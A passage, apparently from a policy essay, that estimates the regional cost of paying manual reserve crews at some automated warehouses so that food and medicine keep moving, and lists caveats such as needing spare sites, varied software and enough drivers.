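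The regulator would also have to add up the results across a region. Suppose 20 similar warehouses serve a million people, and food and medicine make up 30 percent of what they ship. Six warehouses could cover those essentials if each could do all its normal work by hand. At $624,000 a year each, the figure for the imaginary warehouse, six reserve crews would cost about $3.7 million a year, or less than $4 per resident. The other 14 warehouses could automate fully and help pay for the crews. Some electricity markets already do something similar by paying power plants to be available when needed.

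The regulator would have to act while at least seven warehouses still employed pickers, because if only six did, a fire at one could leave too few. It would also need some reserves that used different software and suppliers, and enough drivers to deliver the goods. A ten-person crew might not be able to do all of a site's work, and the cost would rise in proportion to any extra staff. The first round of drills would give a much better estimate than anyone has now.
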